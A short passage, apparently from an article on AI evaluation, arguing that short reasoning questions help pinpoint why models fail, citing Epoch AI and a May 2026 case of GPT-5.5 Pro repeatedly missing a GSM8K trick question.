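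Short questions also help to explain failures. A model that fails a long project may have planned badly, misused a tool or reasoned incorrectly, and the final result often doesn't show which. For this reason, Epoch AI still sees a use for reasoning tests, as long as they reveal where models struggle. Models can struggle even on simple questions. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one of GSM8K's grade-school problems, an accidental trick question that people get wrong too.
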